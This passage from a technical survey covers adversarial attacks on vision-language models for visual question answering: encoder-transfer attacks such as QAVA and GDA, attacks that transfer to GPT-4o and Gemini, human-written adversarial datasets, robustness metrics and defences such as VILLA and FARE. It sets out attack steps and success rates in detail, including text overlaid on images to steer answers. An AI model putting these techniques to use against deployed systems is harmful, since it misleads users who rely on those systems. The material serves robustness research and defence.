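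The main test used only 32 images, each with 50 questions. This design suits the purpose because it measures how one altered image affects the answers to many questions. But few images have that many questions, so the sample consists of pictures that people had asked about unusually often. The 1,600 questions also aren't independent, because if a perturbation works badly on one image, 50 results change together. Zhang and colleagues report variation of usually about one point, but this comes from drawing different random questions and doesn't include the effect of choosing different images.

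A second test, on VizWiz, reduces this concern. The VizWiz test set has 8,000 images with one question each. InstructBLIP scored 33.08 on the clean images, 10.48 after an attack that used the answer loss and the actual question, and 10.69 after QAVA with ten random questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight versions of BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and for two of the BLIP-2 versions the answer loss with random questions was slightly stronger than the alignment loss. The alignment loss's saving in computation is more consistent, since the attack never runs the language model. On the main test, QAVA with ten random questions took 387 seconds and 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 7,788 seconds and 32.6 GB for the answer loss with all 50 known questions.

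### Same encoder, different language model

An attacker can also compute the perturbation on one LVLM and use it on another that shares its encoder. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP both contain a frozen EVA-CLIP encoder, and Zhang and colleagues tested QAVA perturbations computed on each of eight versions of these models against all the others. Images perturbed using the smallest BLIP-2 left the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP with a VQA score of 44.93, compared with 44.85 for images perturbed using that InstructBLIP, so a different language model and a retrained Q-Former gave almost no protection.

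The same method did much less damage to LLaVA, which has a different CLIP encoder. Its score fell from 78.32 to between 63.86 and 68.76, even with momentum and random image transformations to help the perturbation transfer. In captioning, adversarial images made using the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP lowered the CIDEr score of MiniGPT-4, which also uses EVA-CLIP, from 89.7 to 12.9, but lowered LLaVA's only from 116.9 to 82.3.

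Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) report in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* that more recent LVLMs are just as exposed to an attacker who has the model's own encoder. They attacked four open models released in 2024 and 2025, whose encoders contain between 1.6% and 18% of the models' parameters. The attack increases the squared distance between the encoder's features for the clean and perturbed images. A targeted version instead moves the features towards those of another image, chosen at random.

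| Model | Untargeted success at 0.05 | Targeted success at 0.05 | Targeted success at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The budgets are large. Colour values in this study run from 0 to 1, so 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels and 0.20 is 51. Zini and colleagues tested one-sentence descriptions, not VQA. They used a small language model to compare each description with the one for the original image, and counted an untargeted attack as successful if the two differed in meaning. An accurate description can differ from the original by mentioning another part of the scene, so these rates probably overstate how often the models were wrong. The targeted rates avoid this problem because a description of an unrelated picture can't be right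 by accident. They show that moving the features away from the original is much easier than moving them to a chosen place.

### Between unlike encoders

Attacks are harder when the attacker doesn't know the target's encoder. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested seven older attacks and a new one, GDA, on LVLMs with several kinds of encoder. They usually computed the perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 and sent no queries to the target.

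To find out why encoder attacks transfer badly, they compared which patches different models rely on. For each pair of models, they took the 20% of patches most important to each model and divided the number in both sets by the number in either set. For LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14, the result was 0.112. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.111 on average, so the encoder's attention did not predict which patches LLaVA used when writing its answer. A map of the patches that best match a caption of the image did better, with an overlap of 0.223.

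GDA builds on this map:

1. GPT-4o writes a short caption, such as "A red bus waits at a stop."
2. A method called Grad-ECLIP uses CLIP's gradients to score how much each patch contributes to the match between image and caption. It then does the same for each noun phrase, here "a red bus" and "a stop".
3. The attack gives high-scoring areas a larger share of the perturbation budget.
4. PGD moves the image away from the caption, moves all its tokens away from their clean values, and moves the patches for each noun phrase away from that phrase's average clean features.

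The table gives the success rate on captions and the share of wrong answers on TextVQA, at a budget of 8/255. "Weakest attack" is the lowest share of wrong answers among the seven older attacks.

| Target | Vision encoder | Captions, VT-Attack | Captions, GDA | TextVQA errors, clean | Weakest attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
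| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% | 51.2% | 58.8% | 64.2% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | 38.6% | 88.8% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | InternViT | 31.6% | 41.2% | 41.6% | 52.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Own, variable resolution | 31.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT, variable resolution | 28.2% | 33.2% | 8.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

On captioning, VT-Attack and GDA are both weaker against the four models with other encoders than against the two that use CLIP ViT-L/14. GDA was also less successful against LLaVA when the source encoder was changed. Its success rate was 55.4% with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the source, 36.6% with the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2.

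LLaVA's own figure is surprisingly low, given that VEAttack nearly destroyed its captions at half the budget. One possible reason is that GDA used a slightly different encoder as its source. *QAVA* notes that LLaVA-1.5 uses the version of CLIP ViT-L/14 for images of 336 by 336 pixels, whereas GDA may have used the common version for 224 by 224. The scoring also differs. GDA counts as successful only if another LVLM rejects the caption as a description of the original image, so an attack that merely makes the caption vague can count as a failure.

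Much of GDA's lead over VT-Attack comes from how it distributes the budget. GDA's 8/255 is an average over the image, whereas the older attacks cannot change any colour value by more than 8 levels. With GDA's default settings, every pixel gets at least 1.6 levels, and a pixel that scores three times the average gets 1.6 + 3 × 6.4 = 20.8. When Zhang and colleagues gave GDA a uniform budget, its success rates fell to 48.8% on LLaVA, 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% on InternVL3, compared with 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6% for VT-Attack. Concentrating the changes on objects clearly helps, but with the same limit for every pixel, GDA's loss is hardly better than VT-Attack's.

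The TextVQA results are difficult to interpret. The paper defines success as turning a correct answer into a wrong one, which can't happen to an unattacked image, yet it reports success rates of 8.0% to 90.0% for clean images, so the figures must be ordinary error rates. These error rates also differ little between attacks. On Kimi-VL, the weakest attack raised the error rate from 8.0% to 51.0%, and GDA added only about five points.

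This pattern suggests that something common to all the attacks caused most of the errors. Error rates rose most for Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoders accept images at their original resolution. Answering TextVQA questions requires reading small writing. If the researchers shrank each picture to the size CLIP accepts before perturbing it, the shrinking alone could have made the writing illegible. LLaVA shrinks every picture anyway, and its error rate rose by only 8 to 13 points. Testing the models on pictures that had gone through the same processing without an attack would show whether the processing caused most of the errors.

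### Hardened encoders as sources

Mei and colleagues found, surprisingly, that encoder attacks transfer better when they are computed on an encoder hardened through adversarial training. They used two such versions of CLIP, TeCoA and FARE. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of COCO images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for LLaVA and 16/255 for the other models.

| Source encoder | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
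|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Perturbations made on ordinary CLIP are the most effective only against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. They barely affect LLaVA with FARE or the two models on the right. Mei and colleagues attribute this to the kind of change needed to mislead each encoder. Fine noise is enough to mislead an ordinary encoder, but it may not affect other models. It doesn't mislead a hardened encoder, so the attack has to alter something more substantial, which other models are also likely to use.

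A public hardened encoder is therefore useful to attackers as well as defenders. The comparison covers only captions, but switching the source from CLIP to FARE also raised VEAttack's success rate against ALBEF on image-text retrieval, from 16.58% to 35.35%. Mei and colleagues didn't repeat the test on VQA, where the language prior would probably reduce the effect.

In the column for LLaVA with FARE, images computed on TeCoA lowered the score to 25.1, while images computed on FARE itself lowered it only to 48.6. The attack on FARE itself therefore missed much more damaging perturbations, so 48.6 overstates how robust FARE is.

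A source encoder can also be too specialised for its attacks to transfer. Mei and colleagues computed adversarial images on the encoders inside mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, with a budget of 16/255. These images ruined the captions of the model they came from but had almost no effect on any other model. Images from Qwen-VL's encoder lowered Qwen-VL's CIDEr score to 19.3 but left LLaVA's at 119.4, slightly above its clean score. Mei and colleagues suggest that further training moved these encoders' features far from those of standard CLIP.

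### Closed commercial models

Developers of commercial systems don't publish their encoders, so every attack on them has to transfer. Zhang and colleagues report that GDA computed on a single encoder was weak here. Even with a budget of 16/255, it succeeded on at most about 20% of captions from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They therefore computed the perturbation on three CLIP encoders at once and transformed the image randomly at each step. With these additions, the success rates on captions were much higher:

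| Target | VT-Attack | GDA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.4 was no harder to mislead than the older GPT-4o. The success rates depend on an LVLM's judgement of each caption. Zhang and colleagues showed the judge only the original image, so the perturbation couldn't mislead it, and four judges agreed with one another on about 90% of a sample. The researchers didn't check the judgements against human ones on a large scale.

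The evidence for VQA is more limited. The study includes TextVQA results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash but not for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 19.4% on clean images to 43.0% under GDA, and Gemini's rose from 17.2% to 38.0%. Even the weakest older attacks raised these rates to 37.6% and 34.6%, so the doubt about image processing applies here too.

A small medical test comes closer to a question with a fixed answer. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to assign each of 100 perturbed chest X-rays one of four diagnoses, and counted the 61% it misdiagnosed as successful attacks. They don't report its error rate on the unperturbed X-rays, and random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.

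## Datasets and scores used to measure robustness

The attacks described so far search for the most damaging small change to an input. Researchers also call a VQA system robust if it can correctly answer questions that people have written to defeat it, or if it stays accurate under blur, noise and other ordinary variation not optimised to cause errors. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

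Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, describe the difference between optimised perturbations and ordinary corruption as one between the worst case and the average case. If $s(x,t)$ is the score of the model's answer to question $t$ about image $x$, the two quantities for a single question are, in simplified notation,

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}s(x',t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{c}\bigl[s(c(x),t)\bigr],$$

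where $c$ is a corruption such as blur, drawn according to how often it occurs in practice. Questions written to defeat a model fit neither formula, because their authors can ask anything about the picture and don't have to stay close to an existing question.

Worst-case and average-case scores can differ widely even for harmless changes. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) applied 27 changes to each image, such as shifting it sideways by a few pixels, padding it or rotating it by 30 degrees. For the LVLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average change altered 7% of the answers, but 36% of the questions got a different answer after at least one change. That share would have been about 86% if the changes had acted independently, so the instability is concentrated in a minority of questions.

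GPT-4o's figures were 14% and 93%, but it was tested on only 560 images. Most of its instability came from red text written across the picture, such as "Answer 'No'". Sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed its answer at least once for 19% of questions. In these figures, any changed answer counts as instability, even a change from wrong to right.

### Questions written to defeat a model

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, collected a dataset called AdVQA in three stages:

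1. Crowd workers asked questions about a picture and saw a VQA model's answers immediately. They continued until the model made a mistake or they had tried at least ten questions, though they could skip difficult pictures.
2. Two other people checked that the model's answer was wrong, and that the picture was both necessary and sufficient to answer the question. A third person settled disagreements.
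3. Ten annotators answered each question that passed.

Workers asked MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge, 75,669 questions, and 28,522 of them (37.7%) produced a verified error.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) used a similar method in *Adversarial VQA* but collected their dataset, AVQA, in three rounds. Each question went to one of three models chosen at random: LXMERT, UNITER-Base or UNITER-Large. After the first and second rounds, the researchers retrained the models on the new questions and let workers attack them again. The verified error rate was 35.2% in the first round, 49.0% in the second and 34.4% in the third, which used more varied images. Retraining didn't make the models noticeably harder to defeat, and workers needed fewer than two tries per image on average.

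The table gives VQA scores for models trained on ordinary VQA data.

| Dataset | Model | VQAv2 | Human-written test | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdVQA | MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers attacked | 73.56 | 10.33 | 63.2 |
| AdVQA | MoViE+MCAN, retrained | 71.36 | 26.64 | 44.7 |
| AdVQA | ViLT | 64.52 | 27.11 | 37.4 |
| AdVQA | UNITER-Large | 73.57 | 26.94 | 46.6 |
| AdVQA | M4C, which can read text in images | 67.66 | 33.52 | 34.1 |
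| AVQA | BUTD, not attacked by workers | 67.60 | 19.71 | 47.9 |
| AVQA | UNITER-Base | 72.70 | 18.81 | 53.9 |
| AVQA | UNITER-Large | 73.82 | 20.55 | 53.3 |
| AVQA | LXMERT | 72.31 | 19.31 | 53.0 |

People scored 91.18 on AdVQA, so most of its questions are clear. But the size of the drop in model scores depends on how the researchers chose the questions. The copy of MoViE+MCAN that the questions were written to fool scored 16 points lower than another copy with the same architecture and different weights. Part of its failure is therefore specific to its weights, although Sheng and colleagues note that they used AdVQA's validation set to select the version of every other model, which could also explain some of the gap.

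AdVQA also has a different mix of question types from VQAv2. Questions with numerical answers make up 42% of its test set, compared with 12% of VQAv2's. Always giving the most common answer for each question type would score 27.39 on AdVQA, about the same as most of the models.

Li and colleagues also tested UNITER-Base without images. It scored between 17.0 and 21.3 on the three rounds of AVQA, compared with 17.9 to 20.2 with images. On VQAv2, removing the images lowered its score from 72.70 to 45.81. This drop shows that the model can use images, but questions it answered correctly by doing so rarely entered AVQA. The low AVQA scores show that people can easily find questions the model fails on, but not how often it would fail on the questions users normally ask. Li and colleagues recommend reporting results on both VQAv2 and AVQA.

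Resistance to perturbations barely helped with these questions. VILLA-Base, a version of UNITER-Base trained on perturbed features, scored 19.68 on AVQA, less than a point above UNITER-Base. VILLA-Large scored slightly below UNITER-Large on AdVQA.

### A newer model on AdVQA

*FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan et al., 2025) fine-tuned the LVLM PaliGemma-3B on VQAv2 and tested it on ten VQA datasets, including 10,000 questions from AdVQA.

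| Version of PaliGemma-3B | VQAv2 | Rephrased questions | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.42 | 50.10 | 30.46 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 86.29 | 78.90 | 49.82 |
| LoRA with FTP, which limits changes to the weights | 81.77 | 76.66 | 50.99 |

Fine-tuning raised the AdVQA score by 19 points, so training on ordinary questions also helped with difficult ones. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025), by some of the same researchers, also found no loss of accuracy on shifted VQA datasets after fine-tuning. The best AdVQA score in the table is still about 40 points below the human score.

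PaliGemma also scores much higher than the models from 2021, but workers wrote these questions to target the weaknesses of a model from 2020, which was particularly bad at counting and reading. Workers who could see PaliGemma's answers would look for different questions, and it would probably score below 50 on those. A dataset of this kind becomes easier as models change, unless researchers collect new questions using a current model.

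### Blur, noise and a combined error measure

For the Visual Robustness Benchmark, Ishmam and colleagues took 3,000 images and 16,000 questions from VQAv2 and applied 14 corruptions, including several kinds of noise and blur, snow, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Each corruption had five levels of severity. They tested six models and combined five measures into a Visual Robustness Error (VRE), where lower is better. With $E_l$ for the error at severity $l$ and $E_0$ for the error on clean images, the measures are:

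- the increase at the mildest level, $(E_1-E_0)/E_0$;
- the range, $(\max_l E_l-\min_l E_l)/\min_l E_l$;
- the slope of the line that best fits the errors across the levels;
- the average error;
- the average increase over $E_0$.

The VRE is a weighted average of measures, each rescaled so that its values across all models and corruptions run from 0 to 1. The weights are equal by default.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Published average accuracy | Average on corrupted images only | VRE |
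|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 71.3% | 65.7% | 64.7% | 0.230 |
| BLIP | 78.2% | 71.0% | 69.5% | 0.286 |
| VLE | 77.1% | 69.3% | 67.7% | 0.316 |
| PNP | 64.8% | 44.6% | 40.5% | 0.712 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.3% | 71.8% | 70.5% | 0.258 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 79.8% | 72.5% | 71.1% | 0.290 |

The fourth column is clean accuracy minus the published average increase in error. It is consistently lower than the published average accuracy, by exactly the amount expected if that average included the clean images as a sixth severity level. The published average accuracies therefore make the corruptions look slightly less harmful than they were.

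ViLT ranks as the most robust model on the VRE, although it answered fewer questions about corrupted images correctly than any other model except PNP. One reason is that two of the five measures divide by an error on clean or nearly clean images, which penalises accurate models. If ViLT and the larger LLaVA each lost five points at the mildest level, the first measure would be 5/28.7 = 0.17 for ViLT and 5/20.2 = 0.25 for LLaVA. When Ishmam and colleagues gave the average error a weight of 0.6, the larger LLaVA ranked first.

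Because of the rescaling, a model's VRE also depends on which other models are in the test. PNP's extreme results make this worse. PNP chains a captioning model and a text-only question-answering model, with no training on VQA. Its published figures imply an accuracy of about 42% at the mildest level and 40.5% on average over all five. Accuracy drops 23 points for barely visible changes but hardly any further for severe ones, which suggests that the clean score came from a different set-up. ViLT's clean score may also have come from a different set-up, as it matches the figure that Kim and colleagues published for a different VQAv2 test set.

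More recent models still lose accuracy on corrupted images. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), the strongest blur reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about aircraft types from 94.84% to 80.83% when they were multiple-choice and from 89.56% to 61.69% when they were true/false.

### Misleading text, difficult photographs and generated scenes

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, published in April 2026, tested 22 models on images that are difficult because of their content. The models included CLIP, versions of CLIP hardened against perturbations, BLIP-2, and models built on SigLIP-type encoders. The researchers used three kinds of image:

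- VQAv2 pictures with misleading text written over them;
- photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of images that an older classifier got wrong;
- generated pictures of animals in odd scenes, such as green dogs wearing clothes on a foggy day, made from prompts that the researchers had optimised to mislead a classifier.

VQA accuracy fell on all three. SigLIP2 was comparatively stable, and BLIP-2 was more robust with FlanT5 as its language model than with OPT, particularly on the generated pictures. Jia and colleagues also found that hardened CLIP was often less accurate than ordinary CLIP. The hardened model correctly classified only 34.17% of ImageNet-A images and 31.6% of photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. This is further evidence that robustness to optimised perturbations doesn't imply robustness to natural variation.

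The VQA comparison between encoders is weaker evidence. The researchers connected the CLIP encoders to an older question-answering network, while the SigLIP encoders were part of PaliGemma 2, a complete LVLM. The advantage they attribute to SigLIP2 may therefore come partly from the language model. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers for ImageNet-A and the generated pictures, and the paper describes no human check of them, so a model that answers correctly would lose points wherever the reference answer is wrong.

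### How one set of answers gives eight results

Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 photographs of red buses and asks the system what colour each bus is. The ten reference answers are the same as in the earlier bus example, so "red" gets 1 and "orange" gets 2/3 under the simple version of the VQA score.

| Number of photographs | Answer before | Answer after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
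| 40 | red | red | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | red | orange | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | red | crimson | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | red | blue | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | blue | red | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | blue | blue | 0 | 0 |

The five answers of "crimson" are correct, but no annotator used the word. These answers give the following results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VQA score after the attack | (40 + 20 × 2/3 + 8)/100 | 61.3 |
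| Drop in VQA score | 80 − 61.3 | 18.7 points |
| Share of the clean score lost | 18.7/80 | 23% |
| Drop on the 80 photographs first answered correctly | 100 − 66.7 | 33.3 points |
| Success rate if only "red" is correct | 40/80 | 50% |
| Success rate if any listed answer is correct | 20/80 | 25% |
| Success rate if people accept "orange" and "crimson" | 15/80 | 19% |
| Share of answers that changed | 48/100 | 48% |

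One paper may report a 50% success rate and another a loss of 19 points for the same behaviour. *VLATTACK* uses the rule that gives 50%, and *VQAttack* uses the rule that gives 25%.

### Which questions enter the test

In the example, testing only the questions the model answered correctly before the attack removes the eight answers that the attack happened to correct and nearly doubles the drop. Comparing two models only on questions both answered correctly is fairer, but it leaves out the harder questions that only the better model could answer.

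Test sets limited to questions a model answered correctly also include lucky answers, which almost any change may undo. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that small shifts, rotations and overlays changed between 4% and 9% of the answers from five open models. An attack success rate of that size may reflect ordinary instability.

Some attacks also skip questions. Li and colleagues compared their human attackers with three automatic methods that reword questions. One of them, Sememe+PSO, caused errors on 88.6% of the questions it attacked, but it attacked only questions of more than ten words and skipped 94.8% of all questions. Counting the skipped questions as failures would lower its success rate to about 4.6%. The human attackers' rate was 38.1%, but comparing these rates isn't fair either, since the humans could write any question while the automatic methods had to keep the original meaning.

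### Guessing and missing answers

Accuracy on yes/no questions can understate most of the damage to a model, because guesses are often correct. If "true" and "false" were correct equally often in the aircraft test, guessing would score 50%. The model's accuracy fell by 31%, from 89.6% to 61.7%, but its margin over guessing fell by about 70%, from 39.6 points to 11.7. After the attack by Zhang and colleagues, scores on VizWiz were 59.04 for yes/no questions but only 9.54 for "other" questions.

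On AdVQA's yes/no questions, always answering "no" scored 62.28%, so 50% isn't always the right baseline for such questions. A text-only model scored 67.58%, higher than VisualBERT's 55.51%, even though VisualBERT also receives the image.

Scoring against a list of reference answers can also mark correct answers wrong. People scored only 80.78 on the VQAv2 test questions in Sheng and colleagues' comparison, partly because two people can describe the same thing in different words. An attack that changes "red" to "crimson" therefore counts as successful, and crowd workers accepted many of the answers counted as successes for VLAttack. Models that choose from a fixed answer list are at a further disadvantage on AdVQA, because a standard VQAv2 list contains answers to only 77.2% of its validation questions. Accepting near-matches helps, but rules such as the one Fox and colleagues used can also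 accept wrong answers.

A single score also counts all errors equally, although some are easier to notice. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested printed patches on models that locate objects in images. When the researchers switched to street scenes that the patches weren't designed for, the attack's success rate on InternVL3-2B fell from 57.7% to 35.4%. But the share of cases in which the model reported no object fell from 56.7% to 4.6%, so most of the remaining failures gave a wrong object or position, which a downstream system couldn't detect as an error. VQA researchers could similarly count refusals such as "I can't tell" separately from confident wrong answers.

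### Sample sizes, budgets and numbers of attempts

For an attack success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 independent questions, 4.4 with 500 and 1.4 with 5,000. It is larger if several questions share an image. When two attacks are tested on the same questions, the number of questions on which only one attack succeeds matters more. Suppose attack A succeeds on 200 of 500 questions and attack B on 220. If A alone succeeds on 5 questions and B alone on 25, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but if those numbers are 90 and 110, it easily could be. The success rates are 40% and 44% in both cases, so researchers need to publish the results for individual questions.

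A ranking of attacks at one perturbation budget may not hold at another. VEAttack lowered LLaVA's VQAv2 score more than VT-Attack did at 2/255, but less at 4/255. Running an attack for too few steps can also make a model look more robust than it is, as in the captioning test by Schlarmann and Hein. Researchers can check for this by increasing the number of steps until the score stops falling.

The number of attempts on the target also matters. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, one automatic method averaged 3.0 attempts per question and another averaged 39.5.

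### What a result must state

*VTC-AUDIT* (2026), a test of three recent LVLMs under mild image changes, is a good example of reporting. It gives the number of images per dataset, the scoring rule for each, the exact strength of every change and the random seeds. It also repeats the test with a second sample, and the models always choose the most probable next word, so chance in generating the answers can't affect the comparison. An attack on a VQA system needs further details. To be comparable with other results, a study should state:

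- the exact version of the target and source models, and which weights the attacker knows;
- the dataset split, the number of images and questions, and how the researchers selected them;
- the score before the attack on the same questions, after the same resizing and compression;
- the score on each question type, and the score with a blank image;
- the scoring rule, including which answers count as correct and how the researchers treat synonyms, long answers and refusals;
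- the perturbation budget, whether it limits each colour value or an average, and whether it applies before or after resizing;
- the loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts;
- the number of words the attack may change, and whether people checked that the right answer stayed the same;
- the number of attempts on the target, and the results of random changes with the same budget and number of attempts;
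- the margin of error, with results for individual questions where possible.

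## Defences in training and at the time of answering

A developer can make a VQA system harder to mislead through adversarial training, which means training it on perturbed inputs, or by changing how the system handles each submitted image or question without changing its weights. Adversarial training takes a lot of computing time and often lowers accuracy on clean images. Extra processing at the time of answering needs no training, but it may slow down every answer, and its protection may disappear once the attacker learns how it works.

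Adversarial training solves one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,t,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta,t),y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

For each training example, the inner part searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, usually with a few PGD steps. The outer part then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed example. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, so training with three steps takes about four times as long as ordinary training.

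### Perturbing features instead of pixels

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, trained fused models in this way with a method called VILLA. They worked mainly with UNITER, which takes an object detector's features for image regions as input instead of pixels. VILLA perturbs either these region features or the question's word vectors. A perturbed word vector does not have to match a real word, so VILLA does not need to search for substitute words, as attacks on the question do.

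The method minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{at}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{kl}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{std}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{at}}$ is the largest loss a small image perturbation can cause plus the largest loss a small text perturbation can cause. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{kl}}$ compares all the answer probabilities before and after the perturbation. If a perturbation leaves the probability of the correct answer, "red", at 0.7 but moves 0.2 from "orange" to "blue", $\mathcal{R}_{\text{kl}}$ rises. $\mathcal{R}_{\text{at}}$ stays the same because it depends only on the correct answer.

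VILLA saves some computation by using each backward pass both to improve the perturbation and to collect a gradient for the weights. It updates the weights once every $K$ steps, usually three, with the average of the collected gradients. Training still takes about $K$ times as much computation as usual. Gan and colleagues therefore used VILLA for only the last 100,000 of UNITER-Base's 200,000 pre-training steps, and the last 75,000 of UNITER-Large's 500,000.

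The table shows what each stage contributed to UNITER-Base.

| Stages with adversarial training | VQAv2 score | Gain | Average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.70 | – | 78.06 |
| Pre-training | 73.03 | 0.33 | 78.57 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.29 | 0.59 | 78.88 |
| Both | 73.59 | 0.89 | 79.21 |

A developer who starts from an ordinary public checkpoint can thus get about two thirds of the VQA gain from adversarial fine-tuning alone. Perturbing only the image features and perturbing only the word vectors each gave a score of 73.50, almost as high as perturbing both. Adversarial fine-tuning also raised the VQAv2 score of LXMERT, another fused model, from 72.52 to 73.18, while lowering its accuracy on the training data. The perturbations seem to work mainly by reducing overfitting.

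All these scores are for clean inputs, so they don't measure resistance to attack. VILLA leaves the object detector unchanged. A pixel perturbation of 4/255 reaches UNITER only through the detector, where it may shift the region features much further than the perturbations in training did, or change which regions are detected. VILLA also brought almost no improvement on the questions that people had written to defeat VQA models, as described in the previous section.

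### When robust features carry over to a new task

Few developers can afford adversarial pre-training, but they could start from a checkpoint that somebody else has made robust. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a condition under which this works for a classifier with a single linear layer on top of the features. Let $g(x)$ be the features, $f_y(x)$ the score of the predicted answer $y$ and $W_y$ the weights that produce this score. The prediction can't change if every allowed perturbation satisfies

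$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\ \le\ \min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2}.$$

The left side is how far the attacker moves the features. The right side is the distance from the clean features to the nearest point where another answer would win.

In the earlier example of a fine-tuned model, the clean features were (3.5, 1.5) and the margin for "red" was the first feature minus the second, or 2.0. The weight difference is (1, −1), with a length of 1.41, so the features are 2.0/1.41 = 1.41 from the boundary. The perturbation moved them by 3.6 and changed the answer. If no allowed perturbation could move the encoder's features by more than 1.4, the answer would have stayed "red". This limit is sufficient to preserve the answer but not necessary. For example, a shift of (2, 2) has a length of 2.8 but raises both features equally, so the margin stays at 2.0.

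A related result gives an upper bound on how much an attack can raise the average loss, based on how far the attack can move the features. Nern and colleagues tested the bound on image classifiers, using two adversarially trained encoders with new linear layers for three datasets. It held in all six cases but was 12 to 55 times larger than the measured rise, so it is too loose to predict actual robustness.

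Robustness also carried over unevenly in the tests. With the encoder trained on ImageNet, the attack raised the loss by 0.14 on Intel Image, a collection of scene photographs, but by 4.14 on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on Fashion-MNIST, which both contain low-resolution images. Nern and colleagues think this is probably because those images differ so much from ImageNet's. If VQA models behave similarly, a hardened encoder may protect answers about ordinary photographs better than answers about scanned documents.

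The theorem doesn't apply directly to an LVLM, because a language model is far from linear. It also concerns the encoder in the finished system, which can differ from the robust public encoder after fine-tuning. The basic idea still applies, because if an attacker can barely change the encoder's output, the language model's input stays almost the same.

### TeCoA and FARE

Two methods for hardening CLIP's vision encoder, TeCoA and FARE, differ in what they try to keep stable. TeCoA uses class labels. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its vector $\phi(x)$ with the vectors $\psi(t_k)$ of texts such as "A photo of a minibus". TeCoA trains the encoder on perturbed ImageNet photographs $z$ so that each remains closest to the text for its own class $y$:

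$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

FARE needs neither labels nor text. It keeps the features of the perturbed image close to those that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$ gives the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

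If this loss reached zero, the new encoder would give every clean training image the same features as the old one. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing LVLM without retraining the other parts.

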